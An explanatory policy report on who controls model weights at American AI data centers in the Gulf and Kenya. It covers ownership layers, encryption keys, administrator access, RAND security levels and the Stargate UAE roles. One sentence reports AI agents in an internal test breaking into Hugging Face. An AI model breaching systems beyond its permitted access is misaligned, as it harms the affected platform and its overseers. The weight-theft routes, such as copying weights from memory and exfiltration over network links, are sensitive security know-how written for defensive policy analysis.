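# US-operated and host-operated AI data centers abroad: who controls the model weights

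## What does it mean to hold model weights in a data center abroad?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models or run them for users. American cloud companies have operated data centers abroad for many years, and they now place large AI sites there too. The Gulf has drawn the most attention. In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

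A site is US-operated when an American cloud company or AI lab runs the machines, regardless of who owns the building or the chips. It is host-operated when a company of the host country runs them, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi or Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the severity of the security risks depends on the kind of company that operates the site, the work the machines do and how closely the host country's strategy matches that of the United States. Much of the concern is about who could end up with a copy of the weights of the models on those machines.

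### What the weights are and what a copy is worth

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is a long calculation that adjusts these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model gives good answers, after which they stay fixed. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a computer turns a user's request into numbers and computes a reply with the weights.

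*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want them. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and the figure for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Reproducing such a model without stealing it would also require the training data and the developer's methods. Someone who already has the weights still needs enough chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but they might be able to work that out from the weights themselves. The copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or usage rules. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, adds that a competitor can reuse, adapt or sell a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

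All this holds only for a readable copy. Developers can store weights in encrypted form, and an encrypted file is useless without its key.

In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, an informal forum post, Banerjee made the fair objection that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. This does not apply to a government that wants the model for its own use. It is also a weaker objection for a country that hosts a large AI campus, since the chips are already there.

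### How small the file is

Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their size, so a round number has to do. Take a model with a trillion weights. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a shift toward compact number formats, among them one called FP8 that uses eight bits, or one byte, per number. Then:

- 10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte
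- 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits
- 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

A 10-gigabit-per-second link would carry the whole model out of the building in about 13 minutes, or about 27 minutes if the weights were stored at two bytes per number. The file would fit on a single ordinary storage drive.

A terabyte is still large enough to help the defender. Nobody can memorize it or read it out over the telephone, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, points out, and a transfer of that size is harder to hide than a stolen document. This is why there is interest in capping the speed of the outgoing connection. If the hardware let out only one megabit per second, sending a terabyte would take about three months. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought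 them ineffective and harmful to normal service.

### The layers of a site

A campus is a site with one or more data center buildings and their shared power, cooling, network and perimeter. A data hall is the room that houses the servers. The landlord owns the land and building and usually supplies power, cooling and guards. The operator runs the servers and their management software from day to day. One company can fill both roles, and someone else often owns the chips.

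| Layer | What it includes | Who may hold it | What it gives over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Plot, grid connection, water, outer fence | Landlord, utility or state | Power to shut the site down, but no view of the data |
| Building | Data halls, cooling, doors, guards | Landlord, or the operator under some leases | A way to reach the machines |
| Chips | Servers, AI processors, storage drives | Cloud company, leasing firm or host company | A claim to the hardware, including drives that contain weights |
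| Management software | Consoles that install, restart and inspect | Operator | Often the ability to copy what the machines are processing |
| Keys | Secrets that unlock stored weights | Developer, cloud company or operator | The ability to make an encrypted file readable |
| Model | Weights and the code that runs them | Developer, or an operator under license | The choice of which model goes to the site |

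Commercial contracts already divide a site along roughly these lines. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026) covers leases in which the landlord is responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, while the tenant is responsible for its own servers and the AI models on them. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* describes a type of lease in which the tenant takes on nearly all maintenance, which is popular with tenants who want to keep the landlord out once the shell of the building is complete. A foreign landlord may therefore have guards in the corridor or no right to enter at all, depending on the lease.

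The management layer gives an administrator more control than an ordinary login does. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each server's main board. It lets an administrator restart the machine remotely, replace its low-level software and control how it starts up, all independently of the operating system. A party with no account on the system where the model runs may still have an account on this controller.

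The host state can own a layer of the data center through a state-owned landlord or utility. It also has legal power over every party on its territory. Brookings notes that local law may allow the government to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. This is true of close allies too.

### Title, keys, administrator access and possession

A party can "have" a model abroad in four ways, which discussions often conflate and which can be split among different parties. Legal title is ownership of the weights as property. The developer normally keeps title wherever the weights are stored, but title by itself gives only a right to sue. Key custody is control of the cryptographic keys that decrypt the stored weights. Administrator access means having accounts or consoles that can change, inspect or override the machines. Physical possession means having the machines within reach.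 Weight custody, the practical power to read, copy, move or delete the weights, comes from some combination of keys, access and possession.

In a hypothetical case, a lab in San Francisco owns a model and licenses it for use in another country. An American cloud company keeps the encryption keys in a service it runs from Virginia. A local contractor holds the administrator accounts and maintains the servers. The national telecom company owns the data hall, and its guards control the door.

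The lab legally owns the weights but may have no login at the site. The cloud company can keep the files on the drives unreadable by refusing to release the keys. But the chips must be able to read the model while it runs, so once the keys are released, the contractor may be able to copy the weights from a working server's memory. Confidential computing, a set of chip features designed to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing, is meant to prevent this. If the telecom company pulls out a drive, it will find only encrypted data. Its staff could also tamper with a running server, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. In this example, the contractor and the telecom company, the two parties with no legal claim to the model,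 have the closest access to a readable copy.

Real sites combine the roles in other ways. At Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the announced plan was for G42 to build the site and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Even in a domestic data center, the parties have reason to distrust each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users who want their data private, model owners who want their weights safe, and operators who fear malicious code from their own tenants. A site abroad also involves a foreign landlord and a foreign government.

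### Training sites and inference sites hold different things

An inference site holds finished models. Its operator loads the same weights onto many groups of chips and leaves them unchanged through millions of requests. Developers also spread inference over rented chips, shared buildings and distant regions, which is why *CloakLM* rates inference a high-risk phase for theft. The public can already buy access to many of these models, though, so a thief gains unrestricted use of a model whose abilities are known.

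A training site also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. Engineers save them regularly so that a run can resume after a hardware failure, which happens daily and sometimes hourly in large clusters, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Some checkpoints may belong to models that the developer has not released or even announced. Research code and records of past experiments are also likely to be stored nearby. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this kind of know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, rather than stored in a single file as weights are. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect it, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

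The two kinds of site have become less distinct. Labs now use finished models to do research, so Brookings groups "inference for research" with training when it discusses the most sensitive facilities. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from automated research inside the lab, more than from serving customers. If a lab did this research abroad, the site could hold an unreleased model and the results of its research, even if no training took place there. An announcement that a campus is "for inference" is therefore not enough to determine what it holds.

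### RAND's security levels

The field commonly rates the security of model weights on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined each security level (SL) by the attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what RAND would require |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access control |
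| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

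In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. A few thought SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

For sites in some countries, a high SL rating may overstate protection against the host government. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes a foreign government that tries to steal the weights in secret, though it includes armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 attack routes. It also cautions that companies based where intelligence services have used state power on their own soil "will have a significantly harder time" than the analysis implies. That caution is about where a company is based, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a data hall in such a country, whatever the nationality of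 its operator.

Work since 2024 has begun to turn the levels into standards. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security staff from the AI labs, published the draft by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026 and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to a billion dollars. Speakers at a workshop presented the Thiergart draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). But Guo and Tomlinson found in July 2026 that AI data center security still lacked established standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the ten most important jobs still to do.

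RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly revises RAND's earlier verdict. It concludes that developers can build SL5 sites today with proven technology, provided that the sites only run trained models and have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are quite different from a commercial campus that serves millions of customers.

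### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026, although nobody keeps a complete register. RAND did, however, count one certain case, and arguably a second, of a permanent leak of a model that was among the leading ones at the time. It cited press reports on Meta's language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

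Recent warnings about Chinese copying concern distillation, in which the copier sends a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, and the copier needs no access to any data center. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies reported that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

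The clean record offers doubtful reassurance, because most AI companies have no duty to report a security incident. IAPS cites OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for stronger information-sharing rules after AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. State attacks are even harder to count. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

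## Who owns, builds and runs the Abu Dhabi AI campus?

The UAE-US AI Campus is a set of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Developers describe AI sites in units of power because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the project on May 15, 2025. A week later, six companies announced its first cluster, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI infrastructure in the United States. By December 2026, only the buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned capacity, were finished.

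The companies set out their roles in a joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, then its latest AI servers, and Cisco would supply networking and security. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, joined as a partner with no stated task. Under this plan, Stargate UAE would be a US-operated cluster on a host-built site. But the announcement predates any machines at the site, and the partners do not appear to have published a contract that defines what "operate" covers.

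### How the official descriptions differ

The wording is less precise for the campus as a whole. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus, which will be "operated in partnership with several US companies". This leaves it unclear whether G42 is itself one of the operators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more definite, promising in a statement carried in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that "American companies will operate the data centres". A later page on the embassy's website, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes the campus as "built and operated with leading US technology companies and G42", which seems to give G42 a share in running it.

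OpenAI was the least specific. Its *Introducing Stargate UAE* covers the partners, the capacity and the UAE's promised investment in American Stargate sites, but not who will own or run the chips. OpenAI described the project as the first in a program to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". G42 has presented OpenAI as a customer. MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Secures US Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, which covered a G42 statement, reports that G42 is building the cluster "for OpenAI".

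These accounts can all be true, because the two governments were describing all 5 gigawatts and the six companies only the first gigawatt. The joint announcement is the best evidence for Stargate UAE, because every partner endorsed it. Nobody has named an operator for the other 4 gigawatts. Lutnick's promise also deserves some caution, because he was promoting a deal that faced growing opposition inside the US government, as Malay Mail (2025) reported that same day.

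The Commerce Department also wrote that the computing resources are "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The release gives no criteria for approving other providers, so an Emirati company could in principle qualify. The two governments promised to tighten "know-your-customer" rules, which require providers to check who rents their computers. The reservation limits who may sell computing from the campus, but not who may use it. In the joint announcement, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Stargate UAE would let every government agency and commercial institution in the country connect its data to the most advanced models.

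### G42, its owners and its landlord company

G42 is formally private but very close to the state. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes him as controlling the company. Malay Mail listed the shareholders as the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the government's council on AI, and he spoke for the UAE in that role when the two presidents unveiled the campus. The campus's builder and the host government therefore can't be treated as independent parties that might restrain each other.

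G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The developer is Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). S&P Global (2025) calls Khazna the largest wholesale data center provider in the UAE. A wholesale provider acts as a landlord, renting whole halls or buildings to a few large customers, who usually bring their own servers.

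G42 also has its own operator, Core42, which runs AI chips for customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis distinguishes it from Khazna, the group's property arm. Core42 has no role in the published plan for Stargate UAE. If it turned out to own or service the servers there, that would be significant, because its staff know how to run such machines and would have a reason to be inside the data halls.

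### The 500,000-chip split

The UAE has needed US permission to import the most advanced AI chips, which are American products. This requirement gives some indirect evidence about who owns what on the campus.

Two people familiar with the talks described a preliminary agreement to Reuters in May 2025, in a story carried by Malay Mail. The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 through at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would receive 20%, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might build data centers in the UAE. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. A working group would decide later which chips counted as advanced and what security they needed.

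Fortune (2025) gave the same split. It estimated that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. SemiAnalysis instead understood that G42 would hold the import quota for all 500,000 chips, including those for other companies, and keep a fifth of them. Neither the news reports nor the order in which Washington later granted licenses supports this reading.

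All of these figures come from people describing a draft, and the two governments do not appear to have published the final terms. The draft ceiling was much higher than in an earlier American plan, which would have approved up to about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), and some US officials felt their side got too little in return for the increase.

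### Approvals and shipments

In October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first licenses under the agreement. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, The Star reported, but none for G42. The people who described the licenses did not name the buyers, who were presumably American because the draft agreement divided the chips between G42 and American companies. The UAE had agreed to match chip shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, and the approval followed concrete Emirati plans to do so.

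In November, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each receive chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300 processors, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 said in a statement published by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls, would govern the chips.

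Deliveries took another half year. On May 8, 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived and that more were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). In that announcement, he did not say who had bought the chips, how many had arrived or where they would go. They were the first chips delivered under the new partnership, but probably not the first advanced chips in the country, because the Biden administration had issued some licenses near the end of its term.

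In July 2026 BIS changed the system with a new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). UAE government agencies can now receive advanced AI chips without a license, and so can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 have the same permission until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, citing Bloomberg, reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. A sale could make the landlord at Stargate UAE an American-owned company, though the land and everyone on it would remain under Emirati law.

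The rule has also made ownership harder for outsiders to infer. An exporter can ship without a license only if the party receiving the chips and every party using them are on the approved list. G42, Oracle and OpenAI are all on it, so chips that OpenAI uses qualify whether G42 or Oracle owns them. BIS left the address entries for G42 and Core42 blank, so the list does not identify their sites either.

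### Who owns the chips at Stargate UAE?

None of the partners has clearly said in public who owns the chips, which are a large part of the project's value. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large AI sites, lists the chip owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. It also mentions export agreements under which "G42 and/or Oracle" could acquire 100,000 chips a year, which makes G42's ownership less certain than the label suggests. The entry puts the capital cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, while The Straits Times gives $30 billion for the gigawatt.

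The numbers fit G42 reasonably well. The Times of Israel reported in May 2025 that the part of the site due in 2026 would probably contain 100,000 Nvidia chips. If that part is the first 200 megawatts, then:

- 200 megawatts ÷ 100,000 chips = 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server
- 100,000 chips a year × 2 kilowatts = 200 megawatts a year for G42
- 400,000 chips a year × 2 kilowatts = 800 megawatts a year for American companies

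One year of G42's share would fill exactly the two buildings that now stand. This match is weak evidence, because the estimate of 100,000 chips may have come from the quota. The November license also fell short of the quota. If each GB300 processor in that license counts as one chip, 35,000 of them would have filled about a third of the space. G42 would have needed later approvals to fill the rest, unless another owner supplied the chips.

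Statements by American officials suggest different owners for the chips at Stargate UAE. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE would be "owned and operated by American cloud companies". But he was describing the whole country, and G42 could own every chip at Stargate UAE without holding more than its fifth of the national total. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress about "clusters in the UAE used and owned by G42". He did not mention Stargate UAE in that remark, and a cluster that G42 uses itself does not sound like one it is building for OpenAI.

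Oracle could instead buy the servers and place them in Khazna's building, as a wholesale tenant normally would, or an investor could buy them and lease them out. In the July rule, BIS wrote that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. Epoch's answer is still the most plausible single guess for the first phase.

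### How a lab can run models on its host's machines

Labs already run models on rented chips. The Star called OpenAI an "anchor tenant" of the campus, meaning a large customer whose commitment makes a building worth financing. If G42 does own the chips, OpenAI and Oracle are renting both the building and the machines inside it.

The arrangement would then probably work like this. Khazna provides a hall with power, cooling and a network connection. G42 buys the servers, imports them under its own export approval and installs them. Oracle or OpenAI takes over the management accounts, wipes the machines and installs its own software. OpenAI sends the weights in encrypted form and releases the keys only to servers that pass its checks. The servers then answer users' requests, while G42 collects rent and needs no login. As long as everything works, the owner of the hardware might have practically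 no access to the model.

Ownership matters more when hardware fails or the lease ends. Someone has to open failed servers to replace parts, and destroy or remove worn-out drives that have held weights. An owner may also want to inspect its property, or keep an account on the baseboard management controllers to monitor the servers' condition. If the lease expires or the tenant stops paying, the owner can ask for the hardware back. Good encryption and careful wiping would protect the weights in most of these cases. A lease could also transfer all of these tasks to the tenant.

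The partners have not disclosed how long OpenAI's commitment lasts, who repairs the servers, what happens to old drives, or whether G42 can end the agreement and on what notice. It is also unclear how OpenAI and Oracle divide the operator's role. In the joint announcement, Ellison described combining Oracle's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". This suggests that Oracle runs the cloud platform and deals with at least some Emirati customers, while OpenAI runs its models on top. If so, Oracle's administrators would probably have more direct access to the machines than OpenAI's.

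### Construction as of December 2026

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch. A satellite image from November 16, 2025 showed both partly built, with no clear sign of other buildings. By December 2025, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 megawatts. Kamel (2025) reported that this first phase would be completed in the third quarter of 2026. The schedule seems to have slipped by a few months, since The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the first 200 megawatts would come online later that year. It also reported, citing two people, that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

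Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8, 2026, that the developer had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The caption of a photograph supplied by G42 said that the first phase "is now complete". This agrees with Epoch's figure of 100 megawatts per building and its projection that both would be running in December.

A finished building may have no servers yet, or servers that are still being tested. Epoch's entry, updated on November 18, put the site's current computing power at zero, but the group's latest satellite image was a year old by then. Neither the partners nor the press appear to have confirmed how many chips are installed or whether OpenAI is serving customers from the site, so it is possible that no OpenAI model had run at Stargate UAE by early December.

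The embassy's page on the partnership describes a larger first phase, with 500 megawatts coming online in 2026, and GDN Online's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* attributes the same figure to officials. The lower figure is better supported because the six partners used it in their announcement, OpenAI repeated it, and it matches the two buildings. The 500 megawatts might include other sites or capacity at an earlier stage, but neither source explains the difference.

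The timetable for the rest is uncertain. In October 2025 The National reported that the full gigawatt would take three years. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* quotes a G42 spokesperson who had no confirmed dates for the full gigawatt or for the 5-gigawatt campus. Epoch's median estimate for the gigawatt is January 2028. After Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers, the UAE will probably spread the later phases over several locations, according to The Straits Times, although G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

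### Who holds which role

In the table, "documented" means a government or one of the partners has stated the role in a published text, even if only as a plan. "Reported" means the evidence for the role is press coverage or an analyst's estimate. "Unknown" means no public source appears to establish the role.

| Role | Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt) | Rest of the campus (4 gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the land | Unknown | Unknown |
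| Builder | G42 (documented) | G42 (documented) |
| Funder of the buildings | G42 (reported) | Unknown |
| Site developer | Khazna (reported) | Unknown |
| Energy sources | Nuclear, solar and gas (documented) | Nuclear, solar and gas (documented) |
| Supplier of AI chips | Nvidia (documented) | Unknown |
| Supplier of network equipment | Cisco (documented) | Unknown |
| Owner of the chips | Probably G42 (reported) | Unknown |
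| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle (documented) | US companies, not yet named (documented) |
| Main user | OpenAI (reported) | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers (documented) |
| Server repair and disposal of drives | Unknown | Unknown |
| Guards at the data halls | Unknown | Unknown |

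## How do other campuses abroad divide control between US firms and the host?

Stargate UAE is one of several projects in which American companies and Gulf states divide the work of running an AI site. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared four of them using public documents and press reports. In most of them, a local partner owns the physical infrastructure apart from the chips and other computing equipment. Who handles daily operations varies much more. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings in the UAE, while Humain plans to run by itself a large system of Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia.

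CSET published the comparison in October 2025, a month before xAI announced a site in Saudi Arabia, and later news has filled some of its gaps. Most of these projects fit the label "US-operated", but it covers very different degrees of control, from an American company that controls everything inside a locked room to one that shares management of the servers with its host.

### Microsoft inside G42's buildings

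Microsoft has the firmest documented control of any American company in the Gulf deals. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 owns and runs the data center infrastructure, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud on the machines inside. The chips are presumably Microsoft's, since in September 2024 the US government approved their export to a facility that Microsoft operates.

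A contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement governs the partnership between Microsoft and G42. Despite its name, the contract is between the two companies, though Microsoft (2024) described "close consultation" with both governments during the drafting. Neither company has released the text, so its known terms come from Microsoft's statements and from press reports, which Chavez collected. G42 has to check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities, and a joint committee should meet every quarter to review compliance. A breach can lead to financial penalties, and Microsoft can take a dispute to arbitration in London.

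Arbitration keeps a dispute out of the courts of the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs G42. A private tribunal decides the case, and courts in many countries will enforce its award against the losing company's assets. This gives G42 a financial reason to keep its promises. But the award would come long after a theft and could not undo the copying of the weights. If the Emirati government ordered G42 to give it access to the data center, Microsoft's contract claim would still be against G42, which might argue that it had no choice.

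According to Chavez, Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design in connection with the agreement, which would isolate the advanced chips and model weights physically and logically. This probably means a separately locked area inside G42's building, with its own visitor list, network and accounts. G42's guards could then protect the outer door without being able to open the inner one, although G42 would still supply the power and cooling. No public document appears to confirm that Microsoft built it.

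The agreement seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft operates. G42's projects that use other companies' technology appear to fall outside it, as do some that use Microsoft's technology but are not run by Microsoft. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the think tank CSIS, G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its Microsoft agreement outlined. If it did, the agreement would cover at most a tenth of the total.

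Microsoft's own role in the UAE is also growing. Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion* describes a 200-megawatt expansion for Azure, as large as the first phase of Stargate UAE, with the first capacity expected before the end of 2026. Microsoft puts its investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion and has opened an engineering center in Abu Dhabi that develops its products. Some people with Microsoft logins therefore work under Emirati law, whether or not they work on the data centers.

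### The same partners in Kenya

Microsoft and G42 also planned a large data center site in Kenya, where G42 would be a foreign partner rather than a local company. The United States would have some hold over the project through Microsoft, the UAE through G42, and Kenya through its authority over the land and everyone on it.

The project has stalled over a payment commitment. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), the companies asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity each year, and talks broke down because the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. People familiar with the talks said in May 2026 that the group might scale the project back.

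The Gulf states bring their own capital, and a host that finances the buildings can ask for a share of the chips or a role in running them, as both have done. By contrast, Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya mainly as a paying customer, and the reported dispute was not about access to the machines.

### Amazon and Humain in Riyadh

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, has two projects in Saudi Arabia that press coverage tends to merge. One is a cloud region, a group of data centers that any AWS customer can use. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that the region has a budget of $5.3 billion and is on track to open in December 2026. The other is the "AI Zone" in Riyadh, a separate cluster for AI work. AWS and Humain said in May 2025 that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in it. The headline of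 Rijo's *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (2026) attaches the region's budget to the AI Zone, but Chavez treats the two as separate investments.

Humain is closely tied to the Saudi state, much as G42 is to Abu Dhabi's rulers. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set it up in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. The oil company Saudi Aramco later agreed to non-binding terms for a minority stake, with PIF keeping the majority, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

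According to Chavez, AWS will run the AI Zone's cloud on its own servers, and Humain will build and run Saudi language models on that cloud. Amazon is less precise in *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025), where it writes that the two companies together plan to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI accelerators (AI chips). This wording leaves open whether Humain will buy some of the chips or help manage them.

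When CSET made its comparison, the building's owner had not been disclosed. *AWS, HUMAIN to set up unique Saudi AI zone*, in the trade magazine Gulf Construction, now places the chips in "a purpose-built HUMAIN data centre", with AWS deploying and managing them. Humain therefore appears to be the landlord, which would make the AI Zone similar to Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE. But Chavez found no published security agreement between AWS and Humain, so it is unclear whether AWS has anything like Microsoft's right to penalties and arbitration.

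The AI Zone could hold the weights of both American models and Humain's own. If AWS offers American models there, it will run the machines in a building that Humain owns. Humain will depend on AWS to keep Humain's own models private. Each company would have something valuable on the site that the other could damage or withhold, and this might discourage a breach by either side. But Humain can keep copies of its models elsewhere, which may weaken the deterrent.

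In August 2026, AWS said that it and Humain would make up to 50 megawatts available in the AI Zone by 2028. At 2 to 3 kilowatts per Nvidia chip, that is enough for about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, at most a sixth of the 150,000 planned. The number could be higher if many of the chips are Amazon's own and use less power.

### xAI's planned site with Humain

On November 19, 2025, Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a framework agreement for data centers in Saudi Arabia, including a flagship site of more than 500 megawatts. That site alone would more than double the kingdom's data center capacity, which was 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official figures cited by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. Nvidia is to supply the chips. Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center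 in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

xAI and Humain have not named either company as the sole operator of their data centers. In xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), the partners promise to "design, build, and operate" them together. According to Humain's press release (2025), Humain contributes "infrastructure design, construction, and operations", while xAI contributes its experience with frontier models and with getting the most out of large clusters. This most likely means that Humain would run the building, power and cooling, and xAI would run the servers. But Humain also sells cloud computing, and "infrastructure" in that business often includes the servers.

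News reports in 2025 left unclear whether xAI would co-own its planned Saudi data center or be a customer. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) said xAI planned to develop the site with Humain, which suggests co-ownership. Fortune (2025) described a data center that Humain would build for xAI, which sounds more like a customer arrangement. Neither report named an owner for the chips.

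The question is more pressing here because Humain's release describes the site as a place for "training, deploying, and scaling frontier AI models", so it could hold unreleased checkpoints as well as finished models. It would also be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States.

The same agreement provides for using xAI's model, Grok, across the Saudi government and economy, partly through a Humain platform called Humain One. This does not require xAI to give Humain the weights. The platform could send each request to servers that xAI controls and pass back the answer, as thousands of applications do with other companies' models. If Humain ran the servers instead, its administrators could get a readable copy of the weights much more easily.

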